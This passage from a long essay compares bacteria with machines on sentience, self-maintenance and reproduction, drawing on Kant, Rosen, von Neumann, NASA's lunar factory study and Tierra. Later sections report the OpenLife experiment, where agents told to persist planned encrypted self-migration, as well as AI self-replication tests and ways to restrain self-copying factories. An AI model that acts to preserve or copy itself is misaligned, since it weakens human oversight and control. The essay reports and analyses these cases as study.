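He also suggests borrowing containment methods from epidemiology. This is his most practical idea, because isolating infected computers works equally well whether a criminal wrote the program or it arose by accident.

### Do bacteria feel anything?

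The bacterium argument assumes that bacteria aren't sentient, and the biology above doesn't prove it. The account of how *E. coli* finds food doesn't mention feelings, but a full account of how nerves and muscles pull a hand off a hot stove wouldn't have to mention pain either.

The psychologist Arthur Reber argues in *The First Minds* (2019) that all cells are sentient. One of his reasons is that anyone who denies this has to explain how sentience appeared later, in an animal whose parents had none, and nobody has done so. He also thinks a cell without sentience couldn't have survived, because it couldn't have told what was good for it from what was bad.

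The blog post *Ditching Dualism #8* similarly argues that an amoeba must be in a different internal state near food than near poison, and that if the two states didn't feel different, the amoeba couldn't tell them apart. The post acknowledges that it assumes microbes are sentient.

Telling things apart doesn't require feeling. Berg's simulated cell, a few lines of arithmetic, responded differently to rising and falling concentrations. A cell needs different internal states for different conditions, and in *E. coli* the phosphate on CheY provides them. Even if these states felt like something to the cell, the feeling would not help explain how it survives.

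Reber's point about origins is harder to answer, since nobody knows how sentience began. But his own view has the same difficulty, because the first cell came from chemicals that weren't sentient. If sentience could begin with the first cell, it could also have begun with the first nervous systems, perhaps gradually. *Cell consciousness: a dissenting opinion*, a 2024 reply by David Robinson, Jon Mallatt and other biologists, argued that Reber's theory lacks empirical evidence.

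The biochemist Nick Lane has proposed a physical basis for feeling in bacteria, which Anil Seth describes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. A bacterium's metabolism maintains a voltage across its membrane. According to Lane, this voltage gives a single, continuous reading of how well the cell is doing in its surroundings. He also thinks that in animals the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, help produce conscious states, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting mitochondria. This is more specific than Reber's claim, and researchers can test the part about anaesthetics. But a car's fuel gauge also gives a reading of the car's condition, so Lane still needs a reason to think that the bacterium feels the voltage.

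Part of the dispute is about what "sentience" means. Seth, a neuroscientist, avoids the term because some researchers use it for mere responsiveness, which would make both bacteria and smoke alarms sentient.

The evidence favours the usual view that bacteria have no experiences, though not conclusively. If Reber were right, the argument could rest on the weaker premise that bacteria don't plan or understand what they do. That would be enough for Hossaini's purposes, since faint sentience wouldn't make a plague any easier or harder to stop.

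### If consciousness depends on being alive

Seth's own view, biological naturalism, raises a different problem for the comparison. He defines it as the claim that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He leaves open which living things are conscious, but suggests that some may not need to integrate many bodily and outside signals in the way he associates with experience.

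Seth's main opponents are computational functionalists, who think that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the computer is made of. Seth replies that a simulation doesn't usually have the properties of the thing it simulates. For example, a computer forecasting rain doesn't get wet. A simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness were itself a kind of computation, which is the point in dispute. He adds that brains have no sharp division between software and hardware. A neuron's firing depends partly on the chemistry that keeps the neuron alive, so it may not be possible to separate the computation from the living cell.

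Seth's positive case begins with the theory that what we experience is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals, a guess it keeps correcting as new signals arrive. The brain also makes such guesses about the body, mainly to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. This would explain why emotions feel good or bad, since they track how well the body is doing. Seth argues that this regulation continues down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves. Computers don't do this, so he doubts that present kinds of computer could be conscious.

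Seth grants that none of this disproves functionalism. His argument also doesn't show that something without a body to keep alive could have no experiences, even if our own emotions feel as they do because we have such bodies. Seth separates the claim that we can understand consciousness only in light of our being alive from the claim that consciousness depends on life, and he says the first is easier to defend.

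If Seth is right that only living things can be conscious, a robot vacuum cleaner isn't sentient, because it isn't alive. But the bacterium argument is usually meant to extend to machines that feed, repair and reproduce themselves, and Seth doesn't think life has to be carbon-based. A machine that fully did these things might count as living. It would then meet a condition for consciousness that today's computers fail, so it would no longer be an obvious example of activity without sentience.

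Even if a technology were alive, it wouldn't automatically be conscious, since Seth thinks life may be necessary for consciousness but not enough. A simple self-copying machine with one sensor might feel no more than a bacterium does. It would be harder to tell whether a machine was sentient if it had to balance many needs at once, using many senses, to survive. If it were, that wouldn't make it better or worse at spreading, but switching it off could harm the machine itself.

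## Self-maintenance: does any machine keep itself going?

A bacterium keeps rebuilding itself, but a robot vacuum cleaner needs people to maintain it. Immanuel Kant drew a similar contrast between a tree and a watch in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790). The wheels of a watch move one another, and each is there for the sake of the rest, but no wheel produces another. A watch doesn't replace its missing parts, correct its own faults or make other watches. Its cause lies outside it, in a watchmaker who had an idea of the whole before making it.

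Kant wrote that a tree is in a sense both cause and effect of itself. It produces other trees of its kind, and it produces itself as it grows by turning what it absorbs into a material that nothing outside it could supply. Its parts also keep one another alive. The tree makes the leaves and the leaves support the tree, so stripping them off repeatedly will kill it. The parts of a watch, like those of a tree, make sense only in relation to the whole, but they don't produce each other as a tree's parts do.

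Kant also thought it contrary to reason that lifeless matter could have formed itself into something self-maintaining. Few biologists would now agree, but his contrast between the watch and the tree doesn't depend on that claim, because it concerns what keeps a thing going rather than what started it. A watch that made and replaced all its own wheels would belong with the tree, even if engineers had designed it.

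### What a cell does for itself

Twentieth-century theorists used the cell as their example instead of Kant's tree, and tried to say exactly which loop keeps it alive. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger (2023) gives an example from the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr. A free-living cell, such as a bacterium, does three things at once. It builds proteins and fats out of food. It keeps its internal fluid in the right state for new proteins, which are long chains, to fold into the shapes they need to work. And it controls that fluid with pumps in its membrane, which let nutrients in and waste out.

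The pumps are themselves proteins, and the membrane around them is made of fats and proteins that the cell built. If the pumps fail, the fluid inside the cell changes, new proteins fold badly, and the cell can't make working replacements for the pumps.

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis" for this kind of organisation in 1972. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (Connor and Defant, 2026) quotes their definition, in which a system's components continually regenerate the network of processes that produced them and mark the system off as a single thing in space. The cell's pumps do both, since they help to make the next proteins and form part of the membrane. The opposite is allopoiesis, in which a system produces something other than itself, as a car factory produces cars.

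Robert Rosen, an American theoretical biologist, had started in the late 1950s from a narrower question, which was where a cell's enzymes and other catalysts come from. His answer has three steps:

f: A → B

Φ: B → f

β: f → Φ

In the cell, f stands for the enzymes that turn food (A) into building materials (B). Φ stands for whatever turns those materials into new enzymes, chiefly the ribosomes, the large molecular assemblies that build proteins. β stands for whatever renews Φ. Something must also renew β, and Rosen avoided an endless series of such components by proposing that β comes from B, the materials the enzymes make, so no further component is needed. A real cell does something similar, because enzymes and older ribosomes make the parts of new ribosomes.

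A cell has to keep replacing its catalysts because, as *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* explains, no biological catalyst lasts forever, and growth would dilute even one that did. If a cell and its descendants divided ten times without making any more of some enzyme, each descendant would have about a thousandth of the original supply.

Rosen called such a system "closed to efficient causation". In Aristotle's scheme, the efficient cause of a table is the carpenter and the material cause is the wood. A cell takes in materials from outside but makes all the parts that work on them.

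Rosen went further and argued that nobody could realise a living system in a computer. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) objects that the step from f to Φ doesn't follow from the rest of his model, and proposes treating it as a postulate about living things. *Integral Biomathics* reports that other critics concluded his proof that organisms aren't mechanisms is wrong. His criterion is still useful for testing machines, but it doesn't establish in advance that every machine must fail.

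The third theory, from Maël Montévil, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno, begins with constraints, which are structures that channel a flow of energy or matter. The cylinder of a car engine is a constraint because it makes burning petrol drive a piston, where in the open the petrol would only give off heat. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) describes work and constraints as depending on each other, since work requires constraints and building a constraint such as a cylinder takes work.

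A system has closure of constraints when its constraints collectively build one another. In a cell, for example, enzymes direct the chemical reactions that make pumps. The pumps maintain the fluid in which new proteins fold, and some of those proteins become new enzymes.

A candle flame only partly maintains itself. Its heat melts wax, which climbs the wick and burns, producing more heat. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) calls such a loop, in which each process helps to bring about another, a closure of processes. But the flame doesn't make the wick. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) treats closure of constraints as the step "from a flame to a cell".

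### Where the theories disagree

All three theories count a bacterium as self-maintaining, but their requirements differ. Autopoiesis requires a boundary, and *Autocatalytic sets and boundaries* stresses that the system must make this boundary itself. Rosen's model has no membrane, as *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* points out. A mixture of chemicals in an open pond that renewed all its own catalysts could therefore meet Rosen's requirements but not Maturana and Varela's.

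They also differ in how much they claim. Maturana and Varela held that autopoiesis in physical space is both necessary and sufficient for life. Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, replies that it can't be sufficient, because Bénard cells, the regular rolling currents that form in a heated layer of liquid, are autopoietic and plainly not alive. But Bénard cells don't seem to be autopoietic. The currents keep one another turning, but they don't produce the liquid they consist of, so they look more like the candle flame.

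What the theories share is a mathematical form. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) notes that closure in all of them is a fixed point, meaning a state that a process turns back into itself:

F(X) = X

Here X is the organisation of the system, and F is what happens when its processes run for a while. Running a cell's processes produces a cell that can run the same processes, while running a watch's processes wears the watch slightly.

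### A car, a computer network and a power grid

A car has small loops in it. For example, the engine turns an alternator, which powers the sparks that keep the engine turning. But this is only a closure of processes, like the candle's, because the cylinders channel the burning petrol and none of the resulting work goes into making a cylinder. Most of the work that reaches the wheels moves the car, and a little of the rest wears the cylinders away.

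Some computer networks come closer to maintaining themselves. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (Gershenson, Trianni and colleagues, 2018) lists self-healing among the features of living systems that engineers try to build into technology. A network might keep three copies of every file, spread over 100 machines. When a machine fails, the software replaces the lost files from the surviving copies and restarts the lost programs elsewhere. If the program that detects failures crashes, a second program starts a new one. If we look only at the software, the network comes close to passing Rosen's test, because its running programs replace one another.

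A network of 100 machines that keeps three copies of every file uses up its spare machines as they fail. If the files need at least 60 machines, the network can no longer keep three copies of everything after the forty-first failure, and nothing in it can make a new disk. A cell doesn't have this limit, because its ribosomes are hardware that can make more hardware.

A power grid also handles some faults without human help. When lightning causes a short circuit, automatic switches disconnect the line and reconnect it a moment later if the fault has gone. But a crew has to fix a broken pole.

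| | What it keeps going by itself | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Battery charge, engine temperature, flow of oil | Fuel, a driver, every replacement part, a mechanic |
| Self-repairing network | Copies of files and programs | Electricity, cooling, new machines, technicians, new software |
| Power grid | Balance of supply and demand, recovery from brief faults | Fuel or weather, new poles and transformers, crews, operators, paying customers |
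| Bacterium | Its enzymes, ribosomes, pumps and membrane | Food, water, a tolerable temperature |

The bacterium needs only materials and the right conditions from outside, while the machines also need somebody to make and fit their parts.

One could call the grid self-maintaining by counting the crews, the transformer factories and the mines as parts of it. The factories already run on the grid's electricity. Gershenson and colleagues note that a system's boundaries generally depend in part on who is describing it. Maturana and Varela's second condition limits this freedom. The grid makes nothing that determines whether an electrician is inside it, the way a cell's membrane determines whether a sugar molecule is inside the cell regardless of what a biologist says. Rosen's test has no such condition, so a large enough collection of people and equipment might pass it. But that collection would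 be a whole society rather than a machine, and theorists dispute separately whether societies produce themselves.

Kant's example of a house built for rent fits the grid better than the watch or the tree. The house brings in rent, and the prospect of rent led someone to build the house, so in a way the rent is both an effect of the house and its cause. The grid's upkeep is similarly circular, but it depends on people's expectations, whereas no step in the life of a bacterium does. Customers pay for power, and the company sends out a crew because it expects them to keep paying. If it stopped expecting payment, it might leave the pole on the ground.

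### Jaeger's case against artificial agents

Jaeger argues from these theories that artificial intelligence only mimics agency. In his account, an organism's first goal is to go on existing, and it has this goal because it constantly makes itself. Other goals, such as swimming towards sugar, serve that one. People give an algorithm its instructions, its objective, its data and the computer it runs on, so whatever it does is on somebody's behalf. Jaeger adds that a bigger language model would be no different, because agency depends on how a system is organised, not its size.

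He grants that programs can imitate self-production, since some simulated patterns copy themselves and some programs rewrite their own rules while they run. But he thinks even these lack something essential, because engineers design computers to keep software and hardware apart. In a cell, the genes specify the enzymes that read the genes, and these enzymes fold into working shapes only because the whole cell maintains the right conditions in its fluid. No program builds its own chip in this way, and putting the chip inside a robot doesn't change that.

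Connor and Defant agree with him about neural networks, which they call allopoietic because an outside objective shapes them and they produce outputs distinct from themselves. But they present their own program, Minary, as a candidate for the first provably autopoietic program. Minary has a fixed set of evaluators, called perspectives, that all score the same signals. Each adjusts its later scores toward the group's average.

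Suppose one perspective always scores 0.2 below the signal and another always scores 0.6 below it. If the signal is 0.9, they give 0.7 and 0.3. The average is 0.5, so the corrections are −0.2 and +0.2. If the signal is 0.5, they give 0.3 and −0.1, which average 0.1, and the corrections are again −0.2 and +0.2. The signal cancels out, so what the program learns depends on its own make-up and not on the values coming in. Connor and Defant prove that the corrections settle into a stable statistical pattern, and they argue that Minary is therefore closed in Maturana and Varela's sense.

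The proof may be right, but it concerns a different kind of closure. The quoted definition requires a system to produce its own components, and no step in Minary makes or replaces a perspective. The designer supplies all of them, along with their fixed biases. It is interesting that outside signals don't affect what a program learns, but a clock in a sealed case has a similar property.

The weaker part of Jaeger's argument is the inference from who made a system to whose goals it has. Natural selection gave people their hunger, but the hunger still belongs to them. Jaeger could answer that people's hunger is their own because eating keeps them alive, whereas a chess program gains nothing by winning. This difference is a good reason not to say that the program cares about the result, but the program still plays to win and wouldn't play any better if the goal were its own.

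Like Soto and Sonnenschein, Jaeger defines agency narrowly. He allows that algorithms can have purposes and some freedom to choose among tasks, but he denies them "natural agency", which he grounds in self-manufacture. Machines don't manufacture themselves, but we can infer little from this about what they can do while somebody else maintains them. Jaeger also concludes that artificial general intelligence is extremely unlikely, but this conclusion depends on his further claim that algorithms can handle only well-defined problems. A system that can't make its own parts might still be good at solving problems that nobody has defined for it.

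### Parasites, viruses and degrees of dependence

Organisms also depend on other organisms. People can't make nine of the twenty amino acids in their proteins and have to get them from food. A tapeworm has no gut and absorbs food that its host has digested. A virus has no ribosomes, so a host cell has to build its proteins. If these all count as dependence, perhaps machines are just more dependent than organisms, and Jaeger is wrong to draw a sharp line between the two.

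Several writers support this reply. Rennard objects that closure is all-or-nothing, whereas most researchers think that life emerged gradually and has no sharp boundary. *A Matter of Time* (2026) recommends replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a report of how much of a system regenerates from within, how far it depends on its surroundings and how well it withstands disturbance. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, go further and place organisms and machines on one continuum of problem-solving. They point out that everyone begins as a single egg cell, and that embryology has found no moment at which a mass of chemicals suddenly acquires a mind.

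The embryo may well acquire a mind gradually, but the egg cell is an odd example to use against Jaeger because it already maintains itself, making its own enzymes and membrane.

Rosen's distinction between materials and makers helps classify the parasites. Amino acids and digested food are materials, while ribosomes are makers. The tapeworm takes in digested food but builds its own enzymes, ribosomes and skin, so it maintains itself, as the bacterium does. A virus does not, because it relies on its host's ribosomes. Viruses do show that a thing can last for centuries without maintaining itself, provided that something else keeps building it.

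Even if a car and a cell differ only in degree, they are still far apart, just as grass isn't blue even though green shades into blue. Rennard rejects this comparison because the line between the two colours is arbitrary. But an arbitrary line only makes things near it hard to classify, and a machine that makes none of its own parts isn't near it. A self-copying factory might be, and engineers grade such designs by material closure, the share of their own parts that they could make.

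### Six agents that had to pay their way

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to build software that has to keep itself going. They ran six agents, each a large language model with programs that let it remember things, use websites, run code and take payments. The agents' only assigned task was to persist. Every call to the model used money from a budget, and an empty budget counted as death. The published account covers about twelve weeks, ending in mid-June 2026.

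In OpenLife, the model retains nothing from one call to the next. Each time an agent ran, the system gave it text files describing its identity and how it should act, and the agent could rewrite those files for its next run. Other programs continually pruned its stored memories and changed the links between them. This is the closest thing in OpenLife to a cell renewing its parts, and Masumori and colleagues call it "a limited but operational self-reconstructive loop".

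At first the system woke an agent every five minutes. Dozens of wakings a night, at a few cents each, used up most of the daily budget, and the agent did little before going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

The agents started with a fixed balance of 600 dollars, and none of them had earned enough to continue when it ran out. From 9 May the researchers kept them going with an allowance of 15 dollars a day. On day 85, a stranger paid 5 dollars for a book of essays by an agent called sami. This was the first money any of the agents had earned for itself, equal to eight hours of the allowance.

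Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the shortfall. First, websites require phone numbers and tests to prove that the user is human, which shut out software acting on its own. Second, the agents could solve problems they were given but were much worse at finding problems whose solutions would help them survive. The second reason is more interesting here because a bacterium has the opposite abilities. It can't carry out a task someone gives it, but nearly everything it does helps keep it alive. The trial doesn't show how much each reason mattered, because the researchers didn't run any agents in an environment where earning was easy.

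The agents became more active without prompting. Early on, nearly all their messages were replies, but later most were not. However, in late April the researchers had rewritten the agents' instructions. The software's original instructions described each agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals and told it not to pursue self-preservation. The researchers replaced this with a statement that the agents were artificial life, living in the real world. They accept that they can't separate the effect of the new wording from behavior that emerged by itself. Their measure was also rough. It counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, so it could include slow replies.

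The researchers also acknowledge that people created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and added tools during the trial, often because an agent had asked for them. They say they didn't write the project's aims into the prompts, but they didn't hide them either. Several agents came across the research, discussed it and proposed changes to the system. An agent that writes about its own survival after reading that it is an experiment in artificial life may only be writing on the topic it was given.

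The agents did well on operational autonomy, running for weeks without step-by-step direction, and one composed more than a thousand pieces of music. But they had very little biological autonomy. They maintained some text files and memories, while companies and researchers supplied the models, computers, electricity and money. Masumori and colleagues claim "neither closure nor autopoiesis" for them.

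Even the agents' deaths were more like the stopping of Butler's steam engine than the death of a cell. When an agent runs out of money, its files stay on a disk, and somebody could restart it a year later. It stops because the researchers made a rule, and on 9 May they decided to pay rather than enforce it.

The agents worked out a plan for one real danger, the loss of the computer an agent runs on. The other agents would first have to agree that the computer was dead, and an encrypted copy of the agent could then move to another. But somebody would have to own the new computer and let the copy in. Masumori and colleagues suggest that this dependence might help keep such agents in check. They saw no attempts to seize resources or escape containment, but they add that this does not guarantee safety, because people were watching the agents and could halt any of them.

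If an agent did one day earn its 15 dollars, it would, like Kant's house, bring in money that gives people a reason to look after it. It would still fail Rosen's test, since people would make and repair everything it ran on, but a virus also fails that test and still lasts. The agent would keep running as long as it had customers and some company was willing to sell it computing time.

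## Reproduction: machines that make machines

The steam engines Samuel Butler wrote about could reproduce only if people did most of the building. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build another like itself without human help.

Many people thought machines could not reproduce themselves. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) lists the usual objections. One was that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, since an assembly line makes cars but no number of cars could make an assembly line. A harder one was that the machine would need a description of itself to work from. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

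### Von Neumann's automaton

Von Neumann's design has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a description. The constructor, A, builds whatever machine a description specifies. The copier, B, duplicates any description without acting on it. The controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, writes the description as f(A + B + C), because it covers those three machines and nothing else. Reproduction then has three steps:

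1. C switches on B, which makes a second copy of f(A + B + C).
2. C switches on A, which follows the description and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
3. C attaches the second copy of the description to the new machine.

There are now two copies of (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C). The machine uses the description both as instructions and as something to copy, which stops the regress. If A, B and C have 1,000 parts between them, the description lists only those 1,000. It needs no entry for itself because B copies it symbol by symbol, without interpreting it.

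Von Neumann first imagined a robot in a "sea" of spare parts. The robot picks up a part, checks it against the instructions on its tape, and throws it back if it is wrong. When it has joined all the right parts into a new robot, it copies its tape into the new robot and switches it on.

Von Neumann apparently found this too informal to convince a determined sceptic. At the suggestion of the mathematician Stan Ulam, he moved the problem to an unlimited checkerboard. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its present one and those of its four neighbours. He designed a pattern of squares that could extend an arm into an empty region and write any inactive pattern there, including an inactive copy of itself. It could then give that copy the description and start it running. The offspring is as complex as its parent, which disproves the claim that machines can only make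 simpler machines. But the proof is about patterns, which move on the checkerboard only by being erased in one place and rewritten in another.

Copying alone doesn't need such an elaborate design. Pesavento (1995) notes in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* that Christopher Langton later showed that a pattern can reproduce without being able to construct everything else. According to the university lecture *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann thought copying was trivial, since even crystals do it. He wanted to know how complex a machine must be before its descendants can evolve.

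His answer depends on keeping the description separate from the machine. Suppose the description also covers a gripping arm that plays no part in reproduction, and a copying error changes the arm's length from 30 to 35 centimetres. The next machine will have the longer arm and will copy the altered description, so its descendants will have longer arms too. If a machine bends its arm, its offspring will still have straight ones, because the description hasn't changed. An error in the description of the constructor or copier will usually leave the offspring sterile.

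Freitas and Gilbreath say that von Neumann largely did not address evolution, which seems to contradict the lecture. Both can be right, because he worked out how a machine could pass on a change but didn't show that successive generations of such machines would get better at anything.

After James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953, biologists learned that living cells work in much the same way. Butler's engines also had a description, but people copied it and built the engines from it.

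| Von Neumann's automaton | Living cell | Steam-engine factory |
|---|---|---|
| Description | DNA | Drawings and casting patterns |
| Constructor | Ribosomes and the enzymes that help them | Machinists with their lathes |
| Copier | Enzymes that duplicate DNA | Draughtsmen |
| Controller | Proteins that time growth and division | Managers |

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger wrote in 1944 that chromosomes were both the plan and the builder. In an interview for Web of Stories, the biologist Sydney Brenner said that Schrödinger was wrong and von Neumann was right. DNA contains plans for the molecules that build a cell, but it can't build anything by itself.

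The robot in the sea of parts still has a large advantage over a cell because it finds motors and switches floating past, whereas a cell makes its own parts from food.

### A factory that builds factories

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group at the University of Santa Clara designed a factory meant to reproduce without a supply of ready-made parts. It would land on the Moon as a 100-tonne "seed" and make more factories out of lunar soil.

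Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a factory that robots would build. Five paving robots would melt soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight. The other robots would set up the machinery on this floor, under a canopy of solar cells. Mining robots would dig a circular pit around the factory and carry the soil in. One section would separate the soil into useful materials, another would turn these into parts, and a third would assemble the parts into machines. Unpacking would take a working year, and the finished factory would be a disc 120 metres across. After that, the factory would make its own mass in new machinery every working year.

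The group's main worry was closure, meaning whether the factory could supply everything needed for its own construction. Freitas and Gilbreath divide closure into matter, energy and information. A factory with solar cells and good computers could still fail because it lacked a ball bearing.

Every machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own, which may need further machines. If each part requires on average one or more new parts, the list of parts never ends. If the average is 0.5, a factory with 1,000 parts needs 500 more, then 250, and so on, for a total of 2,000. If it is 0.9, the total is 10,000. Freitas and Gilbreath argue that the list must end somewhere, because the world's industry already makes all its own machines. But that industry includes people, and Freitas and Gilbreath admit that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

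Closure also depends on the soil. For each chemical element, the group calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory must process to make one kilogram of machinery:

R = O / (E × I)

O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction the factory extracts, which the group assumed to be 0.93. Iron makes up 13.2 per cent of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, so a kilogram of machinery that was half iron would require about 4 kilograms of soil. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so a kilogram of machinery that was 1 per cent copper would require about 750 kilograms of soil.

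The scarcest element determines how much soil the factory needs, because the factory can extract the others from the same soil. A design using only 18 elements needed 45 kilograms of soil for full closure, while one using the 84 elements of American industry needed nearly 3,000. Yet every design the group compared reached 90 per cent closure with 14 kilograms or less. The last few per cent required far more soil than the rest, so Freitas and Gilbreath suggested importing them from Earth as "vitamin parts", which would be light but hard to make, such as microchips and precision instruments.

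### Who supplies the last 4 per cent?

Earlier studies had estimated that space factories could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure. Those estimates were for factories making other products, not copies of themselves, so 96 per cent may be too hopeful for a self-copying factory. Even so, it shows how much a small gap matters. An article in *Space Solar Power Review* gives the reasoning, which in general form is:

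imports = (1 − c) × m × (2ⁿ − 1)

Here c is material closure (the share of its own mass that a factory can make), m is the mass of one factory, and n is the number of doublings. The last term counts every factory except the original. If c is 0.96, m is 100 tonnes and n is 10, the imports come to 0.04 × 100 × 1,023, or 4,092 tonnes.

| Doublings | Factories | Total mass (tonnes) | Imports for the latest doubling (tonnes) | All imports so far (tonnes) |
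|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 200 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,200 | 64 | 124 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 2,048 | 4,092 |

On the NASA group's timetable, the ten doublings would be complete 22 years after landing. Half of all the imports go into the tenth.

Whoever controls the imports can therefore limit the growth. If the supplier sends only 40 tonnes a year, the factories can build at most ten new ones a year, even if a thousand are able to reproduce. Their number then grows by a steady amount instead of doubling. If the shipments stop, growth ends once the stockpiles run out, and the existing factories begin to fail as their imported parts wear out.

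Raising closure to 99 per cent would cut total imports to 1,023 tonnes, but it wouldn't necessarily make the factories more independent. Because microchips weigh very little, a factory could make 99.9 per cent of its own mass and still depend completely on one chip plant on Earth. The supplier's power therefore depends more on which parts the factory can't make than on how much they weigh.

That power could also disappear. A rival might sell the missing parts, or engineers might redesign the factory to do without them. *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, a later proposal, makes full closure the goal from the start. The plan would begin by landing as little as 12 tonnes of equipment that couldn't fully copy itself. People would operate it remotely, and over about 20 years it would become able to make more and more of what it needed. Withholding imports could restrain the system only until it reached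 full closure.

People could also control a factory through the information it needs. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that a factory needn't store its own plans, since people on Earth could send the instructions as it worked. The NASA group also considered a command to stop reproduction after a set number of generations, and a radio signal to cut the main power. A manufacturer might sell only infertile "mule" factories, but Freitas and Gilbreath expected a black market in kits to restore their fertility. They also doubted that anyone could hold back the technology for long once it was on sale.

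Nobody has built such a factory. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later engineering paper, still treats nearly complete closure of matter, energy and information as the most critical problem. Some machines on Earth help make their own kind. Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese company's plan, announced in 1980, for a plant where robots would make other robots, supervised by about 100 people. RepRap, a 3D printer, can print many of its own plastic parts, but somebody has to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the new printer.

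### Parasites in Tierra

Reproduction is much easier for software, because the computer does the work of the constructor and copier. Around 1990 the biologist Tom Ray used this advantage to start evolution inside a computer. His system, Tierra, was a simulated computer. He started it with a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Tierra introduced occasional random errors. When its memory filled up, it deleted programs, generally starting with the oldest and those that made the most mistakes.

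Ray gave the programs no task. Shorter ones soon became common because they took less time to copy. Then programs appeared that were about 45 instructions long and had lost the code for copying. They reproduced by running the copying code of their neighbours, so Ray called them parasites. They multiplied while hosts were plentiful and declined when hosts became scarce. Some hosts evolved resistance. Others took over the processing time of any parasite that tried to use their code, then used it to copy themselves.

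The essay *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology* holds that programs like these are living things, not models of anything. That is a bold claim to make about an 80-instruction program, but the parasites were a real product of evolution, since nobody wrote or planned them. Tierra shows that copying with inherited errors can produce new ways of life among programs.

But Ray had made it easy for them. He wrote the first program himself and designed an unusually small and forgiving instruction set so that a random change would often leave a program that still worked. Even then, the runs eventually stopped producing new kinds of program. The programs also couldn't have run outside Tierra, because real computers don't execute its instructions.

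### Are computer viruses alive?

Computer viruses and worms spread on real machines. A virus, unlike a worm, inserts itself into other programs. In *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, Spafford (1994) checked viruses against Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin's list of the properties of life.

Computer viruses fit several of the criteria for life well. They contain a representation of themselves, alter their surroundings to their own advantage, and work on computers with many different configurations. The number of infected systems was also roughly doubling every year. One virus, DenZuk, searched for copies of another, Brain, and overwrote them.

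Spafford nevertheless concluded that computer viruses weren't alive. He argued that a virus doesn't reproduce itself any more than the blueprints for a photocopier do, because the computer does the copying. It has no metabolism, because the computer would use the same energy running a game. And it doesn't evolve, because programmers write the new versions. He mentions one exception, in which two strains of a Macintosh virus combined into forms unlike either parent. Most of these were sterile, and he didn't count the process as evolution.

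The first two objections would also exclude the smallpox virus, which depends on its host's cells for copying and energy. So a computer virus may still be much like a biological one, even if it isn't like a bacterium. Spafford's point about evolution is stronger, because the smallpox virus adapted to people without a programmer.

### Why haven't worms evolved?

The Internet Worm copied itself onto thousands of computers in November 1988, and people have been releasing worms ever since. No worm is known to have started open-ended evolution, the continuing production of new kinds of adaptation, though with so many copies one might expect something like Tierra's parasites to have appeared by now and kept changing.

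Spafford thought that a virus able to evolve would have to be enormous, probably bigger than the operating system of the computer it infected. But the programs in Tierra evolved even though they were tiny. They didn't need code to change themselves because the errors came from their surroundings. Spafford's estimate makes more sense for a virus that works out its own improvements.

A better explanation is that ordinary computers produce too few useful errors. Engineers design them to copy files exactly and to detect mistakes. An error that gets through usually breaks the program or makes no difference. If one copy in 10,000 contained an error and one error in a million improved the worm, a million copies would include about 100 altered ones, and the chance that any of them was better would be only about 1 in 10,000.

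Worms also have little time to evolve. Once technicians close the security hole that a worm uses, its slightly altered descendants can't get in either. A programmer can rewrite a dozen instructions at once to exploit a different hole, which random errors would almost never do. New worms therefore come from people, who improve them much faster than random errors could.

More errors probably wouldn't be enough, since Tierra had plenty and still stalled. But an AI system that could write and test programs might make deliberate changes without a human programmer. That would be closer to the large, self-altering virus Spafford imagined.

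### AI systems that copy themselves

Researchers have begun testing whether AI systems can copy themselves. In December 2024 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available language models had each produced a separate, working copy of themselves in at least half of the trials. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested several leading models on the individual skills they would need to copy themselves in the outside world. The models managed many of these but had trouble with others, such as passing identity checks and keeping a copy running reliably. The institute concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of spreading by themselves. More capable models have appeared since, so these results are a poor guide to the limits of the newest ones.

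The tests measured ability rather than inclination, because the researchers set the task. They also supplied the computers. A language model is a very large file of numbers, together with the software that runs it. Copying it means putting that file on an existing machine, so the tests did not involve making a chip.

This difference affects how far the copies could multiply. Suppose a model needs eight chips to run and can get access to 1,000. Those chips could run 125 copies, a number the model would reach in about seven doublings. After that, another copy would have to share chips with an existing one or wait for somebody to build more chips. Each copy of the lunar factory would add to the capacity for making factories, whereas each copy of the model only uses up existing computers.

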